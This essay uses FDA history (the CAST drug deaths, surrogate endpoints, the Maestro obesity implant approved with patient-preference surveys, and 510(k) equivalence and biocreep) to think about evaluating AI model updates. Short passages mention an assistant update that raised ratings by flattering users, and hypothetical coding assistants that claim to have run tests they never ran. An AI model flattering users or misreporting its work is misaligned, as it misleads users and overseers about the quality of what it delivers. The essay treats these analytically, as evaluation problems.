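The final analysis in 1991 barely changed the result. NEJM Journal Watch gives the totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators attributed 43 of the deaths on the drugs to arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo. Other heart causes accounted for 17 deaths on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Moricizine had raised no concern in 1989, but the investigators stopped the moricizine part of the trial in August 1991, also because of excess deaths.

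Thomas Bigger, who chaired the trial's steering committee, told reporters he was "truly stunned and shocked". The FDA and the manufacturers removed the indication for milder arrhythmias from both labels and kept the one for life-threatening arrhythmias, which CAST had not studied. The FDA also became stricter with similar drugs. Its advisers had unanimously recommended one of them, indecainide, in November 1988, but in October 1989 they voted seven to three to limit it and another drug, propafenone, to life-threatening arrhythmias. In Pink Sheet's *Lilly Decabid and Knoll Rythmol Use Should Be Limited to Lifethreatening Arrhythmias*, the FDA's Robert Temple explains that there was too little data to rule out a result like CAST's.

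Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. If all 200,000 users had faced the same extra risk as the CAST patients, the drugs would have killed over 9,000 people in ten months, but many users had different heart conditions. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) compared sales of the drugs with national death rates from coronary disease. The death rates fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no temporary increase as sales rose and fell. The analysis ruled out a toll of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year but could have missed a smaller one.

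### Why fewer irregular beats did not mean fewer deaths

A treatment can affect the outcome by a path that the surrogate does not capture. In simplified form,

$$\text{change in risk of death} = b \times \Delta S + d,$$

where $\Delta S$ is the change in the surrogate (here, the number of premature beats), $b$ is how much each premature beat contributes to the risk of death, and $d$ is everything else the drug does to that risk. A Holter recording measures only $\Delta S$.

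Doctors had assumed that $b$ was large because patients with more premature beats died more often. But a badly scarred heart could cause both the extra beats and the sudden death, in which case suppressing the beats would not reduce the risk of dying. Doctors had also assumed that $d$ was small. Maloney describes how a rhythm drug can turn harmless premature beats into a lethal rhythm, or make the heart more likely to fail when its blood supply is interrupted. A recent review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, similarly attributes the extra deaths to scarring and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts. CAST measured only the sum of the two terms, so its results don't show whether suppressing the beats was useless or did some good that a larger harm outweighed. In 1991 the investigators still described the mechanism as unknown.

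In a later analysis, patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. The easily suppressed patients were less likely to have had heart failure or an earlier heart attack, and a good response to the drug was partly a sign of a healthier heart. Without a placebo group, doctors could easily have concluded from this comparison that suppression saved lives.

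### What makes a surrogate valid

A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) note in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that the published criteria all require it to mediate the treatment's effect, so that a change in the surrogate predicts how the outcome will change after treatment.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known formal criterion in 1989, the year CAST stopped the two drugs. Let $Z$ be the treatment a patient receives, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. The treatment must affect both $S$ and $T$, $S$ must predict $T$, and

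$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

A surrogate passes this test if, once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they took doesn't improve our estimate of their chance of the outcome. Premature beats fail it. If they had captured the drugs' whole effect on the risk of death, and fewer beats meant a lower risk, patients on the drugs would have died less often than those on placebo, but they died more often.

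The criterion is hard to use. Investigators can check it only in a trial that also measures the true outcome, and the surrogate was meant to make that trial unnecessary. They also have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect once they account for the surrogate, and a small trial may miss such an effect. Comparing patients with the same number of premature beats can also mislead, because investigators randomize the treatment but not the surrogate, so these patients may differ in other ways. And a surrogate may meet the criterion for one drug but not for another with different side effects.

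Researchers therefore prefer to collect many trials, ideally of different drugs, and check whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. The evidence for LDL cholesterol is strong enough that the FDA accepts it as a surrogate for heart attacks and strokes, and a company can win ordinary approval for a drug by showing that it lowers LDL. Even then, a new drug could cause harm through a mechanism that none of the earlier drugs had.

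*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that CAST justified a prominent warning for patients who have had a heart attack, but argues that doctors went too far by extending it to people with quite different heart conditions, whom nobody had studied.

### Approval on a surrogate, with a trial to follow

The FDA still approves drugs on surrogates that nobody has validated. Under accelerated approval, introduced in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic, a drug for a serious condition can go on sale if its effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. Everyone involved accepts that some of these drugs will turn out not to work. The policy makes sense when patients would otherwise die waiting, but people with a few extra heartbeats and no symptoms were not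 in that position.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Half became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. They cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each. By May 2026, the FDA had converted 124 accelerated cancer approvals to full approvals and withdrawn 31, according to BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026). Conversion does not always mean that patients live longer, since some confirmatory trials have themselves used a surrogate, such as the time before a tumour grows.

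The policy depends on companies finishing their trials. In 2022 federal inspectors found that 104 drugs had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that the trials for 35 of them were behind schedule. Congress responded that year by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and by speeding up withdrawals. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found from the agency's records that delays are still common among the wider set of studies the FDA orders after approval.

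The accelerated approval of Zepzelca (lurbinectedin) ended on September 30, 2026. The FDA had approved it in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes the confirmatory trial, LAGOON, which compared Zepzelca, alone or in combination, with older chemotherapy drugs in 724 patients. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on the older drugs. These are the company's own figures, and no peer-reviewed journal has published them yet.

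Zepzelca is a milder failure than encainide. The company reported no new safety concerns. Severe side effects from treatment were about half as common as on the older drugs (35% compared with 64%), so some patients might reasonably have preferred it. But for six years doctors prescribed it without knowing whether it extended life as much as the drugs it replaced did.

Confirmatory trials can also reveal harms. When the FDA approved Tazverik (tazemetostat) for two cancers in 2020, it knew that 1.7% of patients had developed new blood cancers. In a later trial that added the drug to a standard combination, 18 of 318 patients (5.7%) developed them, compared with none in the control group. The FDA announced these results in 2026, when the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

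### Do AI developers measure benefit or predict it?

Benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scored answers), thumbs-up ratings and usage can measure the benefit of an update or only predict it, depending on what the user needs. If a programmer wants a function that passes a given set of tests, a benchmark that counts passed tests comes close to measuring the benefit. For a company that has to maintain the code for five years, the same score is a surrogate. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it, which may be all that matters for a joke but not for advice about stopping a medicine.

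An update can raise user ratings in a new way, such as by flattering users, even if higher ratings have gone with better answers across a developer's past models. Doctors had the same kind of evidence linking premature beats to deaths. OpenAI had favourable user ratings when it launched its GPT-4o update in April 2025.

Prentice's criterion suggests comparing answers from the old and new versions that users rated equally highly. The developer could ask experts, or the users themselves some weeks later, how good the advice turned out to be. If the new version's answers were worse at the same rating, the ratings would not capture all of the update's effect on users, and a higher average rating would be poor evidence of benefit.

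## An obesity implant approved with the help of patients' stated preferences

In January 2015 the FDA approved an implant for obesity. Investigators had measured its benefit fairly directly, as weight loss, whereas the heart-rhythm drugs failed because their apparent benefit did not predict survival. The dispute was over whether patients lost enough weight to justify an operation, and the agency had a survey of what patients would accept.

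EnteroMedics, a company in St. Paul, Minnesota, developed the implant, called the Maestro Rechargeable System. A surgeon places a pulse generator under the skin on the side of the chest and runs two leads to the vagus nerve, which carries signals between the stomach and the brain. Rapid electrical pulses block those signals for much of the day, which should make patients feel full sooner and eat less.

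### Two trials and three missed targets

In the first large trial, EMPOWER, 294 people received an early version of the implant, and investigators switched on the treatment in 192 of them. A year later, both groups had lost about 12% of their excess weight (the weight above a healthy level). EnteroMedics suggested that patients had not worn the external power unit for enough hours. *The Role of the Autonomic Nervous System in the Pathophysiology of Obesity* points out that people who used the device longer lost more weight in both groups, so the sham treatment may have had some effect. But this is weak evidence, because people who wear a device as instructed may also be more careful about their diet.

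For the second trial, ReCharge, the company put a rechargeable battery inside the implant. Investigators randomly assigned 162 people to the device and 77 to a sham operation, in which they received a generator with no leads. All had a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of roughly 35 to 45, and all received diet and exercise counselling. During the first year, neither the patients nor the investigators knew who had the working device. The FDA's summary of safety and effectiveness, available in Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, gives the targets and the results at 12 months.

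| Target set in advance | Result |
|---|---|
| Average loss of excess weight at least 10 percentage points above the sham group | 8.5 points (24.4% against 15.9%) |
| At least 55% of device patients lose 20% or more of their excess weight | 52.5% |
| At least 45% of device patients lose 25% or more of their excess weight | 38.3% |
| Fewer than 15% of device patients have a serious adverse event related to the device, its implantation or the therapy | 3.7% |

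The first miss was larger than it looks, because the company had to show that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lay above 10 points, and the interval ran from 3.1 to 13.9. With an interval that wide, the observed difference would have had to be more than 15 points. Still, the interval excluded zero, so the trial showed that the device caused some weight loss.

An FDA reviewer converted the percentages into pounds for the agency's advisory committee, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA panel votes favorably on implanted nerve-blocking device for obesity*. A woman who is 5 feet 3 inches tall and weighs 225 pounds has about 84 pounds of excess weight. She would lose about 20 pounds in a year with the device and 13 at the sham group's rate, so the device itself accounts for about 7 pounds, or 3% of her body weight.

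The gap between the groups widened to 13.5 points at 18 months, but by then patients knew which device they had, and investigators had data on only 72% of the device group and 55% of the sham group. Blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar improved slightly in both groups at 12 months, and the groups did not differ significantly. Anyone who valued the weight loss mainly as a way to improve their health was still relying on a surrogate measure.

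Nobody died in the trial. Six device patients had serious adverse events related to the device, its implantation or the therapy, including two generator malfunctions. Including serious events from the surgery in general, mostly nausea, the total was 14 of 162 patients (8.6%). Milder problems were much more common. Heartburn or indigestion affected 24% of device patients and 4% of sham patients, and trouble swallowing affected 8% of device patients and no sham patients. Eight patients needed further surgery to repair or reposition the device. People with the implant cannot have MRI scans.

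About 20 more patients in every 100 lost at least a fifth of their excess weight with the device than with the sham, so the number needed to treat was about 5. The number needed to harm for heartburn was also about 5. As with natalizumab, these two figures don't show how a patient should weigh heartburn or an operation against being several pounds lighter.

### The committee's vote

The FDA's outside advisers met on June 17, 2014. They voted 8 to 1 that there was reasonable assurance the device was safe, but 5 to 4 that there was no such assurance it was effective. They then voted 6 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. So at least two members who found the evidence of effectiveness inadequate still judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

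That combination is odd because a device company must show effectiveness as well as safety. Karen Woods, a gastroenterologist who voted yes on the last question, thought the company had shown an effect, "just not particularly meeting the exact criteria" it had set. She also saw a need for a treatment between diets and drugs on one side and major stomach surgery on the other, and did not expect the device to do much harm. Woods held stock in a company with a competing product, and the FDA had given her a waiver to take part. The two members who voted no did so because the trial had missed its targets. Others worried that few men or non-white patients had taken part and that nobody knew what the implant would do to the nerve over decades.

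Much of this disagreement is about the 10-point margin, which the trial's designers chose because they thought it represented a clinically meaningful difference. If patients would gladly have the operation for a smaller difference, missing the margin is weak evidence of whether the device is worthwhile to them.

### Choosing between hypothetical devices

The FDA had begun planning a survey on this question by January 2012, while ReCharge was still under way. The Gray Sheet's *Obesity Devices* (2012) described the survey as part of a broader effort by the agency's device center to reconsider how it weighs risks and benefits. According to RAPS's *FDA Plans Study on How Obese Patients Make Decisions*, the survey was meant to help advisory committees judge how much risk is acceptable for a given level of effectiveness. This timing makes the survey much more trustworthy than one commissioned to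 rescue a failed trial.

The agency worked with RTI Health Solutions, a research firm, which surveyed 540 US adults with a BMI of 30 or more. The researchers used a discrete-choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between products that differ in several features. FDA's *Medical Device Decision Analysis* justifies the method on the premise that a product's appeal depends on its features and that people will accept less of one feature to get more of another.

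FDA's *Survey Screen Shots* contains the questionnaire that the agency filed for clearance before the survey. Each person would see eight pairs of imaginary weight-loss devices. The devices varied in

- how much weight the user would lose (5% to 30% of body weight, converted into pounds for that person) and for how long,
- the type of operation and the chance of dying from getting the device,
- how long side effects would last and how likely they were to put the user in hospital,
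- dietary restrictions, such as eating a quarter of a cup of food at a time,
- the effect on a related illness such as diabetes.

One device might offer more weight loss with a higher risk of death, and the other less of both. Researchers infer from the pattern of patients' choices how many pounds of weight loss a 1% risk of death is worth to them, a question few people could answer sensibly if asked directly.

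In the standard model, a device's value to a person is a weighted sum of its features:

$$V = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_k x_k,$$

where each $x$ is a feature and each $\beta$ its weight, positive for features people like and negative for those they dislike. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives only a probability that someone chooses device A over device B:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A} + e^{V_B}}.$$

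If the two are equally valuable, the probability of choosing A is 50%. If A is worth one unit more, it is 73%. Suppose two devices differ only in that A takes off 20% of body weight and B 10%, and 73% of people choose A. The extra weight loss is then worth one unit. In the real survey many features change together, so a computer searches for the set of weights that makes the observed choices most probable. The units have no meaning by themselves, but the ratios between weights show how much of one feature people would give up for another.

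### Maximum acceptable risk

One such ratio is the maximum acceptable risk, the highest probability of a given harm that people say they would accept for a given benefit:

$$\text{maximum acceptable risk} = \frac{\text{value of the added benefit}}{\text{disvalue of one unit of risk}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing 20% of body weight instead of 10% adds 0.8 units of value, and that each percentage point of added risk of death subtracts 1.6 units. The maximum acceptable risk is then 0.8/1.6 = 0.5 percentage points, or 5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. At that risk, people would be indifferent between the two devices.

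If the more effective device also causes a year of heartburn, and people count that as a loss of 0.4 units, only 0.4 units of benefit remain to offset the risk of death. The maximum acceptable risk of death then falls to 0.25 percentage points. A maximum calculated for one harm is therefore too high when the product can cause others. *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* addresses this problem, using a survey on heart-failure implants that carry risks of both death and serious bleeding.

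The same weights also give a minimum acceptable benefit, the smallest benefit for which people would accept a known risk. The obesity researchers built a tool that calculates both. In their published example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a device with a 0.01% risk of death (1 in 10,000) in return for a loss of about 10% of total body weight lasting five years. RTI International's *Patient preferences considered for the first time in FDA decision to approve* gives the same figures for "a patient", omitting "risk-tolerant".

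Maestro does not clearly meet that standard. The woman in the reviewer's example would lose about 9% of her body weight in the first year, which is close to the standard, but the device would account for only about 3 percentage points of that, and nobody had five-year results. The trials also could not show that the risk of death was as low as 1 in 10,000. With no deaths among roughly 480 people who had received the device or its predecessor, the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 1 in 160. Doctors could reasonably infer a lower risk from experience with similar operations. The example covers only one type of patient and one combination of risks, and the FDA could use the tool for others.

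### What the survey contributed to the approval

The FDA approved Maestro on January 14, 2015, for adults with a BMI of 40 to 45, or of 35 to 39.9 with a related illness, who had already failed a supervised weight-loss program. The Hospitalist reported that the agency cited the committee's recommendation, the trial and the survey in its statement. Some patients in the survey were willing to accept the risks of such an implant in return for the expected weight loss. RTI International said this was the first time a patient preference study had influenced a new device approval.

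The FDA had to rely on the trial, not the survey, for evidence that Maestro worked. It used the survey to help judge whether the size of the effect justified the risks. It is hard to know whether the survey changed the outcome, since the committee had already voted in favor and the agency usually follows such votes.

EnteroMedics planned to follow the trial's patients for five years and to track 500 other patients in a registry. *Medical Devices in Obesity Treatment* reports that the device group's average weight loss had fallen to 21% of excess weight by 24 months. Innolitics now lists ReShape Lifesciences as the company behind the device.

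### Objections to using stated choices

Even before the survey began, some physicians and patient advocates urged caution about applying its data, according to The Gray Sheet. One worry is that people choosing an imaginary device don't face surgery, a bill or heartburn, and may choose differently when they do. The trial gives some reason to take this seriously, since 21 of the 157 people who received the working device had it removed within 18 months, 14 of them by their own decision and not for a stated medical reason. But regulators cannot observe purchases of a product not yet on sale. Real choices also reflect advertising, insurance and doctors' advice as well as preferences, whereas researchers can vary each feature of an imaginary device separately.

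An average can also hide differences between patients. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of patients would accept a risk of death of up to 1% for some benefit and the other half only 0.1%. The average is 0.55%, which is no patient's actual limit. A regulator who used it as the cutoff would approve a device with a 0.5% risk, which half the patients consider unacceptable, and reject one with a 0.8% risk, which the other half would accept. *Means Can Be Deceiving* (2025) compares discrete-choice estimates for artery devices with those from a threshold technique, in which researchers typically vary the risk until a person changes their answer.

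The FDA asked whether some group of patients would accept Maestro's risks, instead of relying on the average. Cautious patients lose nothing from approval as long as they understand the risks and can decline the operation. This approach eases the conflict between judging for a population and judging for an individual, but it lets a fairly small group of patients willing to take the risks justify an approval.

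The third objection, that people misunderstand small probabilities, is the hardest to answer. Many respondents may treat 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as equally "unlikely". The lowest risk of death above zero in the filed questionnaire was 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% in the published example. If the final version used the same levels, the researchers had to estimate how people feel about a 0.01% risk from their choices about much larger ones. The filed design also listed one level as "3% (20 out of 1000)", an error the researchers may have corrected before the survey.

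Researchers can reduce the problem by showing risks as counts of people and testing whether respondents understand them. The questionnaire included a question to check understanding, and people who got it wrong saw a separate screen. *Pretest Results Memorandum* (Gonzalez, Johnson and Hauber, 2012) describes nine face-to-face interviews held to test the draft. Such steps can catch confusing wording, but they can't ensure that a person who understands "1 in 10,000" weighs it consistently.

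### FDA guidance on patient preference information

The FDA calls this kind of evidence "patient preference information," and in 2016 it published guidance on how device companies can voluntarily submit it. The Medical Device Innovation Consortium is a partnership of regulators, companies and patient groups. Its *Patient Centered Benefit-Risk Project Report* (2015) stresses that such information supplements clinical data and does not reduce what a company has to prove.

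Companies have rarely used the option. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* counted five device decisions completed by 2020 that had used preference information, and attributed the low number to uncertainty about how to design an adequate study and a lack of agreed methods. *A Proposed Framework for Patient-Focused Policy* noted at about the same time that the FDA's guidance on using preference data covered devices but not drugs. The agency's 2023 guidance on drugs allows for such data, and its February 2026 draft is specifically about preference studies.

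Researchers continue to run patient-preference studies. *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss* (Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2025) uses a discrete-choice study to inform decisions about artificial limbs. *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments* (Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues, 2018) goes further by applying patients' weights to trial results for epilepsy drugs, to rank the drugs by expected value to patients.

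### Whose weights should decide between capability and honesty?

A developer that releases a more capable but less honest model has implicitly decided how much dishonesty the extra capability is worth. Unless it asks users, that decision reflects its employees' weights. It could instead show users pairs of imaginary coding assistants that differ in how many tasks they finish, how often they claim to have run tests that they never ran, and how often they go along with a user's mistake. If finishing 70% of tasks instead of 60% were worth 0.9 units, and each percentage point of false claims cost 0.3, users would accept up to 3 more false claims per 100 tasks. (These numbers are invented too.)

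Such a survey has an advantage over thumbs-up ratings, which flattery can raise, because respondents judge a description of the flattery instead of receiving it. Someone might enjoy being flattered and still choose the assistant that flatters less. Choices based on descriptions seem the better guide to what people want from an assistant, provided they can picture how a false claim would harm them.

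The weights users give to benefits and harms should count most when the harm falls on those users and they can keep the old version. The FDA could rely on a risk-tolerant group because everyone else could refuse the implant. If a developer replaces the old model for everyone, cautious users can't refuse the new one, so the developer should give their weights much more influence. It would also need to ask about the preferences of people who never use the assistant but depend on work done with it.

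## How the FDA compares a changed device with its predecessor

The FDA judged the obesity implant on its own merits, but a company with a new version of an infusion pump or a surgical tool usually has to show only that the new version is "as safe and effective" as a legally marketed device, called the predicate. The company notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling and waits for clearance. The process is called 510(k), after the section of the law that requires the notice. Shapiro writes in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* that about 98% of devices needing FDA review before sale take this route, and defends it as the right approach for most of them.

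FDA rules require companies to file for a change to a device only when it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or when it is a major change to the intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes how makers of AI-based device software can also agree on planned changes with the agency in advance.

A developer preparing a model update is in much the same position as these companies, because it also has an existing product whose behaviour it knows fairly well.

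### What reviewers ask before they weigh anything

FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the questions in order.

1. Is the predicate device legally on the market?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, the FDA clears the new device.
4. If not, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?
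5. If they don't, are the company's test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, or the answer to the fourth is yes, the FDA ends the comparison and refuses clearance, however good the new device may be.

The agency calls a question "different" if it did not apply to the predicate and poses a significant concern for the new device. One of its examples is a tool for dissecting embryos that uses a laser, where the predicate cuts mechanically. Reviewers have to ask what the laser's heat does to the embryo. The laser might turn out to be safer overall, but reviewers cannot learn that by comparing it with the mechanical tool, which does not heat the embryo.

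Another example is a biological indicator, a batch of bacterial spores that a hospital puts through its sterilizer along with the instruments. In the old version, a colour change or glow means some bacteria survived. The new version uses bacteria genetically engineered to glow when they make a particular enzyme. Bacteria with too little of the engineered DNA could survive without glowing, and staff would wrongly believe the instruments were sterile. The old indicator could not fail in this way, so its record provides no evidence of how often the new one would.

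A change of purpose can have the same effect. Suppose the FDA has cleared a surgical device for destroying heart tissue, and its maker now wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. Reviewers would need to know whether destroying the tissue cures the disorder, as well as whether the device does it safely. Surgeons would also have to destroy tissue in a much more extensive pattern. The FDA would require a full application for premarket approval. For novel devices with lower risks, companies can instead use a route called De Novo, where the FDA judges the device without a predicate too.

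These early steps seldom stop a device. The FDA says it rarely refuses clearance at the fourth step, and that only about 10% of refusals are due to a new intended use. This may be because companies avoid filing for devices that would fail, or because reviewers are reluctant to call a question "different".

A refusal for weak evidence has milder consequences, because the company can file again with better data. Those data rarely have to come from a clinical trial. Fewer than 10% of 510(k) filings include clinical data, and most rely on laboratory tests. But if a company changes how its software interprets a patient's anatomy or physiology, the FDA may want tests on patients to check that the new version performs as well as the previous one.

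### The 2018 table

The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) sorts new devices by whether their total benefit and total risk are higher or lower than the predicate's. Lenz (2018), in *Final Guidance Issued for Considering Benefit-Risk Factors in 510(k)s with Different Technological*, explains that this guidance applies only to the last step in determining substantial equivalence.

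| | More risk than the predicate | Equal or less risk |
|---|---|---|
| **More or equal benefit** | Benefit-risk assessment | FDA generally clears the device |
| **Less benefit** | FDA generally refuses | Benefit-risk assessment |

In two of the cells, the FDA does not need to weigh benefits against risks. A new blood-clotting test that gives more reproducible results without added risk should pass. A sleep apnoea device that reduces breathing interruptions less than its predicate does and causes more complications should fail.

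In the other two cells, reviewers consider much the same factors as for a full approval, including evidence that patients would accept a higher risk for a higher benefit. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices* (2026) lists 510(k) filings among the reviews in which the FDA can use such evidence.

The table looks more permissive than the text around it. The FDA cautions that it will generally find a new device not equivalent if risk rises or benefit falls. Both mixed cells also include cases that only leave the patient worse off, with more risk for equal benefit or less benefit for equal risk. The agency says it would probably refuse a device that offered less benefit without less risk. When risk rises, it considers whether precautions could reduce that risk. A company whose device falls in a mixed cell therefore has to show that the device belongs on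 the market despite the added risk or lost benefit.

The FDA decides whether a new device is "as safe and effective" as the old one in a single judgment, relying on the same legal duty to weigh benefit against risk that governs full approvals. A device with somewhat more risk can therefore pass if it also does more good. Read literally, the phrase could support a stricter rule that requires the new device to be at least as safe as the old one and also at least as effective. Under that rule, no gain in effectiveness could make up for a loss of safety.

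Mark DuVal, a lawyer for device companies, objected to the weighing in a November 2018 webinar on the guidance. He told FDA staff that a 510(k) device should inherit the presumption that its predicate is safe and effective, and that the agency was adding a requirement Congress had never passed. The staff replied that the standard had not changed, that they expected few filings to need an assessment, and that the assessment was only an aid to the decision. DuVal has a point that companies chose this route partly to avoid proving a device's worth from scratch, but a presumption about the old device can hardly cover a risk that only the new one has.

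### Three hypothetical devices

The FDA illustrates the mixed cells with invented or simplified cases, and warns that they do not predict its decisions on real devices.

The first is a rongeur, a powered tool that surgeons use to cut away bone near the spine. The new version has a different shape and cuts deeper, so it is more likely to injure nerve roots, blood vessels or the membrane around the spinal cord. It also reaches awkward places more easily and shortens the operation, so patients spend less time under anaesthetic and are less exposed to infection. The company's laboratory tests were not designed to measure the added risk, but the company also compared the two tools in an animal study. Injuries were rare, though more common when surgeons used a larger size than they needed. The company added instructions for choosing a size based on measurements taken before surgery. The FDA would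 probably clear the tool, because the increase in risk was minimal and came with a real benefit.

In the second case, a company has adapted a hospital infusion pump, which delivers fluids and drugs into a vein, for use in ambulances and helicopters. The new pump is compact and battery-powered. Laboratory tests simulated worst-case conditions, including vibration, impact, humidity and changes in altitude. After repeated exposure, the pump's calibration drifted, so it could deliver too much or too little of a drug. The company showed that more frequent maintenance reduces this risk, and changed the labeling to call for maintenance after every 100 hours of use in transit. The FDA would probably clear the pump because it could be used to treat patients in transit, or large numbers of patients in an emergency.

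The FDA's reasoning about the pump assumes that the new pump has already been found to have the same intended use as the old one. That finding is more debatable than the comparison that follows it, because the new pump mainly benefits patients whom the old one could not have treated at all. The agency's 2014 guidance lists a move from hospital to home among the changes that may create a new intended use, and a move from hospital to helicopter seems at least as large. A stricter reviewer could have found a new intended use, ended the comparison, and required the company to prove the pump's worth independently.

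The third device, a laser for toenail fungus, has less risk and less benefit than its predicate. It uses a different wavelength and much less power, and has minimal side effects. In the company's clinical study, the new laser would count as equally beneficial if it successfully treated a majority of patients. It did not meet this criterion, and its response rate was lower than the old laser's. The company's photographs also did not match its data. The FDA would probably refuse clearance for inadequate evidence.

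The old laser presumably did little harm, so patients would gain little from a safer but weaker version. Such a trade can be worthwhile when the existing product is dangerous. The unreliable data may have mattered just as much. The bone cutter and the pump were both riskier than their predicates, but their makers had measured the added risk and had tested a way to reduce it or described one in the labelling.

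### Non-inferiority and its margin

Reviewers also need a way to decide whether a device that performs slightly worse in a study is still "as effective". In another of the FDA's examples, a company designs a study to show that a synthetic condom is non-inferior to a latex one, meaning that it is not worse by more than a set amount, called the margin.

A company cannot establish this by reporting that it found no significant difference. A small study will often find none simply because it is small. Instead, let $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ be the shares of uses in which each condom slips or breaks, and let $M$ be the margin. The new condom is non-inferior if

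$$\text{upper end of the 95\% interval for } (p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}) < M.$$

The FDA's example includes no figures, so the ones below are invented. Suppose latex condoms fail in 2.0% of uses and synthetic ones in 2.6%, and the company set a margin of 2 percentage points before the study. Whether the synthetic condom passes then depends on how many uses the study records.

| Uses of each type | 95% interval for the added failures | Result |
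|---|---|---|
| 500 | −1.3 to 2.5 points | Not shown to be non-inferior |
| 3,000 | −0.2 to 1.4 points | Non-inferior |
| 10,000 | 0.2 to 1.0 points | Non-inferior, but worse |

(The calculation treats every use as independent. In a real study the same couples would use many condoms, which would usually widen the intervals.)

With 500 uses, the synthetic condom fails the test even though the difference is not statistically significant, because the study cannot rule out 2.5 extra failures per 100 uses. With 10,000 uses, it passes even though the whole confidence interval lies above zero, meaning that it is almost certainly worse, by about 0.6 failures per 100 uses.

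A margin therefore allows the new product to be slightly worse than the old one, and no statistical method can determine how much worse is acceptable. Statisticians often start from the old product's advantage over nothing and require the new one to keep a large part of it. Beyond that, someone has to decide how many extra failures to accept in exchange for the new product's other advantages.

In the FDA's example, the synthetic condom met its target for overall failures but slipped slightly more often than latex. The agency would probably clear it because it gives an option to people with a latex allergy, for whom latex condoms were never much use. The company would have to print a warning that only people with the allergy should use it, which is meant to keep everyone else on latex condoms because they slip less.

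### How small losses add up

The synthetic condom could itself become a predicate. Suppose a second company compares its product with that one, a third compares with the second, and so on, with each new condom's failure rate 0.6 percentage points higher than the last. After five steps, the failure rate would have risen from 2.0% to 5.0%. With 10,000 uses of each type, all five would pass when compared with their immediate predecessors. But the third would not pass if compared with the original latex condom, because the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference would be about 2.3 points.

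Statisticians call this biocreep. If each comparison allows a loss of up to $M$, then $k$ comparisons in a row allow a total loss of up to $k \times M$. Comparing every new product with the same original would limit the total loss to $M$. Many changes are improvements, and later ones can make up for earlier losses, but comparing each product only with its predecessor does not prevent a gradual decline.

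The law gives companies considerable freedom to choose the predicate. It can be a device that was on sale before May 28, 1976, when Congress first required this kind of review, so a chain may begin with a product that the FDA never examined before it went on sale. According to the agency's 2014 guidance, a device cannot serve as a predicate if the FDA removed it from the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated. A device that its maker stopped selling because it worked badly can still serve as one.

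Metal-on-metal hip implants, in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup, became the best-known example of what can go wrong. In some patients, wear between the two surfaces released metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled its ASR hips in 2010 after British registry data showed that about one patient in eight had needed a second operation within five years. DePuy did not have to test the ASR XL, the version for total hip replacement, in a clinical trial before selling it in the US. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ASR XL's predicates back through more than five decades and 95 devices. Some of the earliest were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had long since abandoned.

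The hips differ from the condoms in that the effect of each change on patients went largely unmeasured, so nobody knowingly accepted a small loss at each step. The designs changed gradually, and each one looked similar enough to those before it. Gaffney (2014), in *New FDA Draft Guidance on Bringing New, Innovative Devices to Market*, cites the hips as a case where failure to appreciate the differences between versions had disastrous effects. A strict margin would not have helped without a study to apply it to.

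In July 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, published a review of the 510(k) process at the FDA's request. Its committee concluded that finding a new device similar to an earlier one cannot show that the new device is safe and effective, particularly when nobody had established this for the earlier one. It recommended that the FDA design a replacement for the process instead of trying to repair it. The committee did not claim that the devices already on the market were generally unsafe.

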